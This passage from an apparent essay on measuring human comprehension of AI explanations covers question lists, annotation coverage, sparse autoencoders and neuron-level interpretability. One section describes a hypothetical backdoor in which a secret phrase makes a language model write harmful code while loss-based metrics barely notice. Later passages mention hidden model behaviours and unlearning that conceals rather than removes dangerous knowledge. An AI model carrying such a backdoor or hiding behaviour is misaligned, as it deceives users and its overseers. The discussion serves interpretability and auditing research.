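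The elimination depends on how one reads the questions. Most people who ask why a filter rejected an email probably want to know what in the email led to the rejection, and a counterfactual that changes a few words gives them an answer. Renftle and colleagues recognise this reading but set the question aside because they think a full answer includes the model's history. Their claim that current methods answer only one question is therefore too strong for the ordinary sense of "why".

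They are right, though, that some things worth knowing about a model are missing from every simplified version of it. In the bank example, finding out where the model fails means comparing its decisions with what borrowers went on to do. An examiner who listed only the questions they could answer with the available tools might leave this one out.

### Questions that an explanation leaves open

People also answer questions when an explanation lacks the information needed to answer them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* tested 200 people recruited online in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms. To explain models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease, it showed 101 participants explanations of logistic regression models and 99 participants explanations of decision trees. Each participant saw four types of explanation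 in random order: the model's structure, a picture of how two inputs affect the prediction for one person, a counterfactual, and a bar chart of how important each input is overall.

Participants judged each statement as true, false or impossible to infer. If a statement was about unspecified information, the right answer was always "impossible to infer". For example, a bar chart might show that body mass index and insulin are important to the model without showing whether higher values raise the predicted risk.

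The best explanation depended on the kind of statement participants judged. On stated information, they were right 85% of the time with the picture, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. On unspecified information, they did best with the counterfactual and significantly worse with each of the others, but even with the counterfactual they were right 39% of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

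Participants who knew more of the stated information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. For the bar chart and the model's structure, participants who over-interpreted the explanation were more confident than those who correctly said that they could not infer the answer.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people make these mistakes. They first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, a curve showing how the prediction for one applicant changes as one input varies. All nine judged an input's importance by the shape of its curve, for instance by assuming that the steepest curve belonged to the input that had affected the score most. The plot does not show this, because an input can have a steep curve and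 still have contributed little to the current score. Showing participants other explanations that contained the answer did not reliably correct them, and some took the new explanation as confirming their mistaken reading.

The main experiment had 316 participants. Each saw one of two explanations, either ICE plots or a chart showing how much each input had contributed to an applicant's score, under one of three conditions. Some saw the explanation with only a brief note about it. Others could also question a chatbot that told them when the explanation could not answer their question, and why. The rest had a chatbot that did this and then gave them another explanation containing the answer. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered five types of question about each of two new ones, without the chatbot:

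1. Which two inputs had the biggest impact on the score?
2. Did a given input contribute positively or negatively?
3. Would the score go up or down if that input increased?
4. Which single input could the applicant change to get a score of 50?
5. Does something that holds for this applicant, such as which input matters most, hold for all applicants?

Each participant answered ten questions. They could answer the first two from the contribution chart and the third and fourth from the ICE plots. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

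| Condition | Contribution chart, answerable | Contribution chart, unanswerable | ICE plots, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gives another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants' scores on the answerable questions rose, whereas they would have fallen if participants had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. On the answerable questions about ICE plots, the full chatbot raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone.

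The result depends heavily on the mix of questions. People who saw only the contribution chart would score 67.6% on a test with only answerable questions and 28.7% on one with only unanswerable questions. Xuan and colleagues used four answerable questions for every six unanswerable ones, which gives about 44%, but they report an overall accuracy of 49.3% for this group, which does not fit that mix. The benefit of the full chatbot over the explanation alone would be 12.8 points on the first test and 37 on the second.

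Unlike the items in the bank example, an unanswerable question tests whether a participant understands the limits of the explanation. A participant who correctly answers "cannot tell" may know nothing more about the model. Another might guess from a steep curve that an input matters most and happen to be right about the model, but her answer would be marked wrong. This makes sense for catching bad reasoning, but it means that such questions cannot simply replace questions about the model.

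About 77.5% of the questions that participants asked the chatbots went beyond what the explanation in front of them could support. This figure is approximate because a language model sorted the questions. An examiner who asks only about what an explanation shows would evidently miss most of what these participants wanted to know.

### Changing the list without teaching anyone anything

Dropping an item from the bank's list raised the mean above 0.60, and splitting an item can do the same. All five inspectors knew the first item, which inputs the model uses. Suppose the examiner splits it into three: whether the model uses income, whether it uses debts and whether it uses payment history. Everyone knows all three. There are now seven items with a weight of 1/7 each. Each engineer knows six of them, loan officer A knows five and the other two officers know four each, so the mean is

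(6 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 4) / (5 × 7) = 25/35 ≈ 0.71.

The model now passes at a threshold of 0.7, which it failed before. In general, suppose that the mean over n equally weighted items is M, and that a share p of the inspectors knows one of them. If the examiner splits that item into k parts that the same people know, the new mean is

M′ = (nM + (k − 1)p) / (n + k − 1).

As k grows, M′ approaches p. Splitting the item on inputs into ten parts would raise the mean to 0.86, while splitting the item on failures, which only one inspector knows, into three would lower it to 0.49. An examiner can change the mean this way without intending to, since they may naturally write more questions about topics that are easy to ask about, and people probably know more about those.

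A simple repair is to split the old weight of 0.2 among the three new items, which keeps the mean at 0.60. This works only if the examiner has already decided that the inputs are one topic worth a fifth of the score. Someone who started with the seven-item list would see no reason to merge three of them. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that "why" questions may matter more than others in XAI but still weight all questions equally, which they call "probably the only objective solution". Equal weighting is easy to apply consistently, but it gives "whose" as much influence as "why", and the result still depends on how finely someone has divided the list.

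The checklist used by Winikoff and colleagues avoids inflation in another way. It groups smaller items under a main one, which an assessor normally ticks only if all the smaller ones are ticked. Splitting an item therefore cannot raise the result, though adding a new requirement can lower it.

Items can also overlap. Anyone who knows the direction of every input's effect (the second item in the bank example) must also know which inputs the model uses (the first), and so gets credit twice. If the examiner removes the first item as redundant, the mean over the other four falls to 0.50, and loan officer C, who knows the inputs but not their directions, loses credit for something he knows. Sovrano and Vitali note a similar overlap, that "why" can be rewritten as "what is the reason", but include both among their archetypes. Their program removes only duplicate details, so both questions remain.

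People also do not always draw the conclusions that follow from what they know. Engineer B can work out the model's output for a new case, so in principle she could try different inputs until she found a change that reverses a decision. She has not done so and gets no credit for that item. Giving her credit for everything that follows from her knowledge would raise her score from 0.8 to 1 and the mean to 0.64. The score would then measure what people could work out with enough time, which is often not what the bank needs to know.

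An inspector who has no idea where the model fails and one who is confidently wrong about it both get 0 for that item, although the second is more likely to do damage. An examiner could subtract marks for confident mistakes. If loan officers B and C each lost 0.2 for false beliefs about the failures, the mean would fall from 0.60 to 0.52. But somebody would also have to choose the size of the penalty.

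The list could also include items for avoiding particular false beliefs, sensibly limited to mistakes that people actually make. Without that limit, the list would be endless, and most items would give every inspector credit for avoiding beliefs that nobody holds, such as that the model uses shoe size. Xuan and colleagues found such mistakes in interviews before they tested for them. Asking participants how confident they are, as in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, helps to separate a false belief from a guess.

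Even a careful list may lack something important. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, notes that it is never clear in advance which knowledge will prove relevant. For example, none of the bank's five items covers whether the model puts people born abroad at a disadvantage, perhaps through their addresses, and the bank may not think of this until a regulator asks. An examiner can still decide on the topics and weights for a stated purpose before testing anyone, and use the same list for every model in a comparison. This prevents anyone from adjusting the list to suit the result, but it cannot show that the list is complete. Some researchers therefore look for items in the parts of the model, which do not depend on anyone having thought of the right question.

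## Dividing the model itself into parts

Anyone who takes the information items from the parts of a model has to decide where one part ends and the next begins. A person who knows what every part does may also not know what the parts do together.

### Annotating the calculation

In December 2025, *Explanation Beyond Intuition* proposed a criterion for inherent explainability based on such a list. To apply it, an analyst draws the model as a graph. Each node is an input, an operation or an output, and each edge passes a value from one node to another. The analyst then picks out subgraphs and annotates each with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for it. The evidence may be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the subgraph and seeing what changes. For example, the hypothesis might be that one subgraph makes the predicted risk lowest at age 50, and the evidence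 might be that the slope of its function is zero and increasing at 50.

These leaf annotations do not show whether the model adds the results of two pieces or multiplies them, so the analyst also needs composition annotations, which state, with evidence, how the pieces combine. The annotations form a tree, with a composition annotation for the whole model at the top. A complete tree of valid annotations is sufficient, but not necessary, for a model to be inherently explainable.

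The progress so far is the model's "explainedness", a pair of numbers:

explainedness = (structural coverage, compositional coverage).

Structural coverage is the share of nodes that the leaf annotations cover. Compositional coverage is complete when every necessary combination has a valid annotation, but the paper gives no formula for partial compositional coverage.

Suppose a model has three nodes, the inputs x₁ and x₂ and the output y, and computes y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1. It needs only one composition annotation, so its compositional coverage is either 0 or 1.

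| Annotations so far | Structural coverage | Compositional coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of x₁ contributes 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Also: each unit of x₂ contributes 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Also: y is the sum of the contributions, plus 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row follows a rule from another example in the paper. A node counts as covered if it belongs to an annotated piece and the annotations include every edge that leaves it. No edge leaves y, so y already counts as covered, although nobody has yet explained how x₂ affects it. With the first two annotations, someone who sees the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 knows that they contribute 2 and 6. She needs the third to know that the output is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 rather than, say, 2 × 6 + 1 = 13.

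Structural coverage also depends on how the analyst draws the graph. In the paper's four-node example, an input feeds two middle nodes, and both feed the output. Annotating the path through one middle node covers that node and the output, so coverage is 2/4, or 0.5. But a node can stand for any function, so the analyst could draw the annotated middle node as two operations in a row. Coverage would then rise to 3/5, or 0.6, without any new knowledge. Taking the items from the model therefore does not prevent the kind of inflation that splitting a question causes.

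The paper's main example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. The explanation has 12 leaf annotations (one for each predictor), four composition annotations for groups of predictors, and one for the whole model. The paper gives this explanation the maximum score, (1, 1). Yet its hypothesis about smoking is that ex-smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, while the evidence below it gives 9% for women and 8% for men. Someone who learned this hypothesis would believe something false about the model. Only valid annotations are supposed to count, so the score's accuracy depends on how well the annotations were checked.

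In the scoring scheme, the 17 annotations would be information items. Full coverage shows that somebody has written them, but inspectors may not have learned them. The paper treats its readers as the people who verify the explanation but does not test what they comprehend.

### Rules about behaviour

One can also divide up a model's behaviour instead of its machinery. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) ask in *EXSUM* how much of that behaviour a person's general beliefs about a model describe, and how accurately. Their main example is a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. SHAP, an XAI method, gives each word a number for how far it pushed the prediction towards positive or negative.

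In one sentence, "memorable" got 0.48, the highest number of any word in it. A person might conclude that the model gives high numbers to very positive words in general. Zhou and colleagues turn this belief into a rule, which names the words it applies to and the range in which their numbers should fall. They measure three properties of a rule:

- coverage, the share of all words to which the rule applies;
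- validity, the share of those words whose numbers fall in the range;
- sharpness, which is 1 minus the chance that the number of a randomly chosen word falls in the range.

| Rule | Range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words more positive than "memorable" | 0.479 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| The same words, with a wider range | −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |
| Nine rules together | varies | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

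The natural conclusion from the single sentence was wrong for about 97% of the words it covered. Widening the range makes the rule right nine times in ten, but the rule then tells us little more than that very positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

The nine rules took about three hours to write. They cover every word, partly because one of them applies to nearly all the words the others leave out. Their validity is 89.4%, but their sharpness implies that random numbers would satisfy them about 74% of the time. The earlier correction for guessing reduces 89.4% to roughly 60%. Zhou and colleagues describe this understanding as crude.

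They also tried giving each word its own range, based on the explanations of 30 sentences. This produced more than 500 rules, and similar words had very different ranges, so nobody could form a general picture of the model from them.

Coverage weights each rule by how often it applies. Stop words, such as "the" and "of", make up 47.5% of the words in the nine-rule set, so someone who understood only how the model treats stop words would have covered nearly half of its behaviour by this measure. Negations make up 1.2%, even though a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The values for stop words should be close to zero, but a range from −0.05 to 0.05 was right only 64% of the time.

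The rules describe the numbers that SHAP produces, so they are only as faithful to the model as SHAP is. Zhou and colleagues treat SHAP's faithfulness as a separate problem.

### The share of loss explained

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often weight their explanations by how much they matter to the model's performance. A model's loss is a number that measures how bad its predictions are, and training reduces it. To test an explanation of one part, a researcher replaces the part's actual output with the output that the explanation predicts, and checks how much of the performance survives:

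share explained = (L_removed − L_explained) / (L_removed − L_intact).

Here L_intact is the loss of the unaltered model, L_removed is the loss without the part, and L_explained is the loss when the explanation's predictions replace the part's output. Suppose these are 2.0, 3.0 and 2.1. The explanation then accounts for 0.9/1.0, or 90%, of what the part contributes. This percentage depends on how the researcher removes the part. If the researcher sets its output to its average value instead of zero, the loss might rise only to 2.5, and the same explanation would account for 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

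A more serious problem is that loss is an average, usually over ordinary text. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a language model, so that a secret phrase makes it write harmful code. The phrase occurs in one of every 100,000 passages, and an explanation that misses the backdoor raises the loss on those passages by 5. The average loss rises by 0.00005. In the example above, that lowers the share explained by 0.005 percentage points, too little to notice. If the phrase never occurs in the test text, the share does not fall. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related objection to recent studies of neural networks. Their results depend on the prompts the researchers used, but much of the reason for studying these models is to anticipate what they will do in new situations.

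The measure also doesn't limit how complicated an explanation can be, so an exact copy of the network accounts for 100% of the loss even though it explains nothing.

A high share is still worth having if people can follow the explanation. Anyone who could account for 99.9% of a language model's loss in terms that people understand would have learned a great deal about the model. But the remaining 0.1% may contain the behaviour that matters most. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* advises caution with all such figures, because it is hard to know in advance which part of a model is most important to explain. Researchers can calculate the share separately for text that worries them, such as requests for help with weapons. But they have to think of the worrying cases first, which is also a weakness of question lists.

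### Looking for natural parts

All of these measures would be easier to defend if a neural network had natural parts. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* argues that dense networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, have no visible boundaries along which to divide them. Even a small one, with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output, has 336 edges and therefore 2³³⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹, possible sets of edges, far too many to search.

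A model can have a huge number of possible sets of edges and still be easy to divide into parts. A regression with 10,000 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets of edges, but anyone can divide it by giving each input its own annotation. The number of sets matters only if there is no better way to find the parts than trying every set.

Anthropic (2023) describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to understand a network by breaking it into components that are easier to understand than the whole. A network's individual units are neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Anthropic concluded that neurons, though the obvious candidates, were the wrong components because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

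Superposition is a popular explanation for polysemantic neurons. In this field, a feature is an interpretable property of the input that the model computes, such as whether a text is in German. On this account, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, if one feature raises the activations of two neurons, and another raises the first and lowers the second, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

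To recover the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations x into another list f(x), usually much longer, in which most numbers are zero. It then rebuilds the original as

x̂ = W·f(x) + b,

where W and b are numbers learned in training. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λS. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, S is a penalty for using many entries of f(x) at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry in f(x) is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature. They choose the number of latents themselves.

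Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders produce the right list of parts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

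Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, and some of these made the rebuilt activations more accurate. The smaller autoencoder was therefore incomplete. They then trained further autoencoders on the latents themselves. A latent for Einstein broke down into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, so it was not atomic.

The penalty for using many entries partly explains why a larger autoencoder does not simply find smaller units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can assign one to each colour and each shape, so it needs two to describe a blue square. An autoencoder with nine latents can assign one to each combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one for a blue square, which reduces the penalty.

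The choice of list can change a comprehension score even when the network and the inspector's knowledge of it stay the same. An inspector who understands how the network represents everything except triangles knows five of the six latents on the first list and scores 5/6, or 0.83. On the second list, she knows the six combinations without a triangle and scores 6/9, or 0.67.

Leask and colleagues do not rule out that canonical units exist. They advise researchers either to look for such units with other methods or to choose the autoencoder size that suits the task.

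### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

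The essay gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90% of these halves have one main job, often with smaller related ones. 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but both the models and the tools have changed since then. When Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with a more modern design but the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

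The standard for a single job is generous, however. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a normal expansion to related inputs, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations count, and discourages readers from treating them as precise.

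Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of their work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it pushes the output towards "John" in both cases.

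They also found that facts are not stored in individual neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. To learn how a model recalls something, an inspector would therefore have to understand a group of neurons and how they work together.

The most detailed numbers come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire. In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which a language model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the comparison was random text, but this is an easy test because even a vague description is enough to rule out random text.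 Predicting strong activations word by word was harder. Replacing the real activations with those predictions undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron, a version of the share of loss explained. Both tests show that the descriptions contain useful information, but a language model made the predictions, so neither measures how much a person would learn.

The result on weak activations is less encouraging for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Anyone following a single step would therefore have more neurons to understand in the larger model, even if each had a clear meaning.

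Neurons have an advantage over the latents of an autoencoder because the network's design fixes the list of neurons, while researchers who choose different autoencoder sizes get different lists of latents. But language models also have attention heads, which move information between words, so neurons are not a complete list of parts. It is also unclear whether neurons are atomic. Tigges and colleagues accept that some are truly polysemantic, and they describe a neuron by a small set of roles when one role is not enough.

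*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The new measurements by Shone and Dunlap and by Tigges and colleagues partly answer Potts. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, so both could be right. A researcher could know the main job of nine neurons in ten and still have almost no idea how they produce an answer together.

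### From the parts to the whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that XAI has mostly explained isolated aspects of a system's behavior, such as which inputs influenced a decision or what change would have reversed it, and that no collection of such results reveals how the system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows that it mattered but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to written words for it, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

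Kästner and Crook object to using separate methods piecemeal, but they recommend dividing a model into parts, provided that researchers also put the parts back together. In their main example, researchers traced how the first five layers of Inception v1 detect curves, a process that involves about 50,000 parameters. Simple filters combine into short lines, then into longer lines and early curves, and finally into curves. One of the researchers built an artificial version by setting its parameters by hand to follow this account, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is better evidence than a written description of how the parts combine, because a seriously mistaken account would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

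Compositional coverage is meant to fill the same gap, and it does for a model as small as y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1. The gap is harder to fill for PREDICT. A tree with n leaf annotations needs at most n − 1 composition annotations if each joins at least two pieces, and PREDICT needs only five. But any of the 66 pairs of its 12 predictors might interact, and the tree includes an interaction between two groups only if somebody writes it into an annotation.

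Age and diabetes are in different groups. At age 40, diabetes roughly doubles a patient's risk, but at 70 it raises the risk by less than half. According to the annotation at the top of the tree, the groups' contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. This is true only because the annotation for diabetes already accounts for age. An inspector who remembered that the contributions add up but forgot this detail would overestimate how much diabetes matters in older patients. An examiner could catch this by asking about diabetes in a patient of 40 and a patient of 70.

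In a regression with 10,000 inputs, covering the combinations clearly fails to produce understanding. A single annotation saying that all the contributions add up is true and completes the tree, but it tells people almost nothing about why the model makes its predictions. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* accepts that this explanation is formally complete but would probably fail its separate requirement that the audience understand it. Elsewhere it describes the same case as a failure of compositional coverage, although by its own definitions the coverage is complete and the audience's comprehension is missing. Grouping the inputs into, say, demographics, laboratory results and medicines might help, but arbitrary inputs may have no meaningful groups.

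Kästner and Crook value an account of the whole system because it lets people predict what the system will do in new situations and intervene in it. Covering the combinations of parts therefore answers them only if an inspector can also use that information to predict and intervene. A test could check this with cases in which the parts interact.

No such account exists for a large language model, and the curve detectors are only a small part of an image classifier. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers need not explain every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network. They add that a fairly abstract description is enough for some purposes. They give no general standard for how much is enough, since that depends on the purpose.

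Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at fully decomposing models into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that over the preceding year the team moved towards work that would benefit safety sooner, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing its causes. Lindsey gives practical urgency as a reason, so the change is not evidence that decomposition is impossible.

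Partial knowledge of the parts can already help with such work. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They also found that most methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. An auditor can make discoveries like these without understanding the whole model, but would need to understand much more of it to be confident that nothing else was hidden.

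## Who the inspectors are

In the bank example, the two engineers average 0.80 on the five items and the three loan officers about 0.47. At a threshold of 0.6, the model is explainable to the engineers but not to the loan officers. The verdict on a mixed panel depends on how many of each the bank invites. If a share q of the panel are engineers and each group keeps its average, the mean is

M = 0.80q + 0.467(1 − q),

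which reaches 0.6 when two in five are engineers. That is exactly the bank's mix. One more typical loan officer would lower the mean to 0.58, and the model would fail.

Both engineers can work out the model's output for a new case, while none of the three loan officers can. But two of the loan officers know what change would reverse a decision, compared with one of the engineers.

### Experts and lay people

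Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, showed the same explanations to 96 students in a university AI course and to 83 people recruited online who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined they were stranded space explorers and watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its actions, such as "I will stand still." The third displayed unlabeled numbers that its learning algorithm had assigned to the possible actions.

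Participants ranked the robots on five qualities. Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. On understandability, the students had nearly nine times the lay people's odds of giving a higher rank to the robot with the numbers. The lay people had about three times the students' odds of giving a higher rank to the announcing robot.

These rankings do not show that the students comprehended more. Many thought the numbers would help them debug the robot, but only a small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number. Even they could not have learned from the numbers why one action was better than another. As a group, the students found this robot less understandable than the announcing one but ranked it as more intelligent. Some lay people also considered it intelligent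 because they could not follow it. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports a similar result from nine experiments with 6,698 people. Jargon made explanations harder to comprehend but more satisfying, because readers assumed that it filled gaps in them.

Experts do not always do better in studies that test comprehension either. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested human resources managers on a system that recommends job candidates. A list of important features improved understanding mainly among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as high. Counterfactuals and summaries of the model's criteria either made no difference or reduced understanding, particularly among managers who rated their knowledge lower. Yet those who rated their knowledge as high understood less overall, perhaps because some had overestimated what they knew. Researchers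 who rely on self-ratings to recruit experts could easily get a similar group.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) found only a small gap between novices and experienced participants. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used a tool that explains the inner workings of language models and then answered multiple-choice questions. Those with the most experience of language models got 100% right, those with some experience 98%, and novices 95%. The paper credits the tool with lowering the barriers to comprehension, but the questions may have been easy. Even the novices were studying computer science, so this result gives little reason to expect loan officers to do as well.

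Many comparisons between novices and experts are too small to be conclusive. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) measured usability and satisfaction among ten novices and ten experts. If groups of that size took a comprehension test and about half of each group answered a question correctly, the margin of error on the difference would be about 44 percentage points. Larger studies often include very few experts. Of the 316 people in the main experiment by Xuan and colleagues, 11 reported extensive knowledge of AI and six reported extensive knowledge of credit applications.

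Doctors often have expertise in their subject but not in AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 33 studies that measured whether clinicians could comprehend explanations. Twenty-five found a positive effect, six had mixed results and two found a negative effect. However, many of these studies relied on ratings, and one found that clinicians' actual comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that subject experts can be greatly overconfident about their understanding of explanation methods they helped to design.

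Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, compares how much AI assistance improved the performance of expert and non-expert clinicians. The two groups gained about equally in nine studies, experts gained more in two, and non-experts gained more in six. These results are weak evidence about comprehension, because a junior doctor can make better decisions by following good advice without understanding how the AI produced it.

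### Uncertainty for a particular user

Some researchers have put the user into the definition of explainability itself. In *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020), each case has a user signal u, which records something about the case from one user's point of view. If the model detects hate speech, for example, u might be whether a message contains a word that this user associates with hate speech. The conditional entropy H(h|u) is the average uncertainty about the model's prediction h that remains once u is known:

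H(h|u) = −(average of log p(h|u)).

The subjective explainability of the model is then

E(h|u) = C − H(h|u),

where C is a constant that keeps the result from being negative.

Suppose the bank's model refuses half of all applicants. One inspector sorts applicants into two equal groups, those with high debts and those with low debts, and the model refuses 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Measured in bits, the remaining uncertainty is

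H(h|u) = −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47.

Another inspector sorts applicants by how neatly they filled in the form, which has nothing to do with the model's decisions, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit. With C = 1, the same model has an explainability of 0.53 for the first inspector and 0 for the second.

Zhang and colleagues use this measure to train models by adding the entropy, multiplied by a number λ, to the error that training minimises. This favours models that make similar predictions about cases the user considers similar. A larger λ makes the predictions fit the user's view more closely but eventually makes them less accurate. If the user's signal predicts the right answer well, though, adding the entropy can make the model more accurate.

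The measure captures how well someone could predict the model from the signal, whether or not the user can. An inspector who believes that the model prefers applicants with high debts would be wrong about 90% of them, but the entropy would still be 0.47. A model that refuses everyone has an entropy of zero, so it is as explainable as possible to every user, even if nobody knows why it does this.

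### Able inspectors or easy questions

A high score on a comprehension test may mean that the inspectors are able or that the questions are easy. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and widely used in educational testing, gives each person an ability a and each question a difficulty d. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − d))).

An inspector with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of answering one of difficulty 2. An inspector with an ability of 3 has a 73% chance on the harder question. A researcher who knows only that two people each scored 73% on different tests can't tell which of them is more able, but if both answer the same questions, she can estimate their abilities and the questions' difficulties separately.

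The inspectors' ability can't be separated from the difficulty of the questions if the engineers take one test and the loan officers another, with no questions or people in common. Scores depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so high marks for the engineers could equally mean that they are able or that their questions are easy. A set of shared questions usually solves this problem.

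Perfect scores also make ability and difficulty hard to estimate. The most experienced students in the ELIA study answered every question correctly, so the data put no upper limit on their ability. Similarly, all five of the bank's inspectors know which inputs the model uses, so the data put no lower limit on that item's difficulty.

The Rasch model also assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and the bank example violates this. For the engineers, working out a new case is easier than finding what would reverse a decision, but for the loan officers it is harder. With five people, this could be chance. If the difference persisted among hundreds of people, no single set of item difficulties would fit both groups, and the bank would have to report their results separately. Such reversals seem likely, since engineers and loan officers learn about the model from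 different kinds of work.

The Rasch model also does not account for guessing, because its predicted chance of a correct answer falls towards zero as ability falls. More complex models add a guessing rate for each question, but fitting them takes more data.

### Choosing whom to test

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) distinguish five classes of stakeholders: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The classes overlap and contain very different people, such as novice and expert developers. Langer and colleagues start from what stakeholders want, such as fairness, safety or the ability to fix errors, whereas Zednik sorted stakeholders by the questions they ask about a system. In Langer and colleagues' view, explanations help people get what they want by helping them understand the system. They drew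 these wants from more than 100 publications, most of which only claimed that explanations would satisfy them.

One reason to test the people affected by a model's decisions is that they may want to contest those decisions. But a refused applicant usually sees only one decision and has little reason to study the rest of the model. A test on applicants should probably focus on the items they need, such as what would have reversed the decision.

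The loan officers have to act on the model's output. Langer and colleagues note that users like these are seldom technical experts but work more effectively when they know what to expect from the system. Officers who don't know where the model fails can't tell when to overrule it, and the engineers' knowledge helps them only if the engineers pass it on. Testing trained specialists makes more sense when specialists will do the work, such as repairing or certifying a model.

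A bank could also test only the best inspector it can find, which would show how much somebody can comprehend. Or it could treat a team as a single inspector that knows an item if at least one member does.

| Inspectors | Mean score | Best member | Pooled score |
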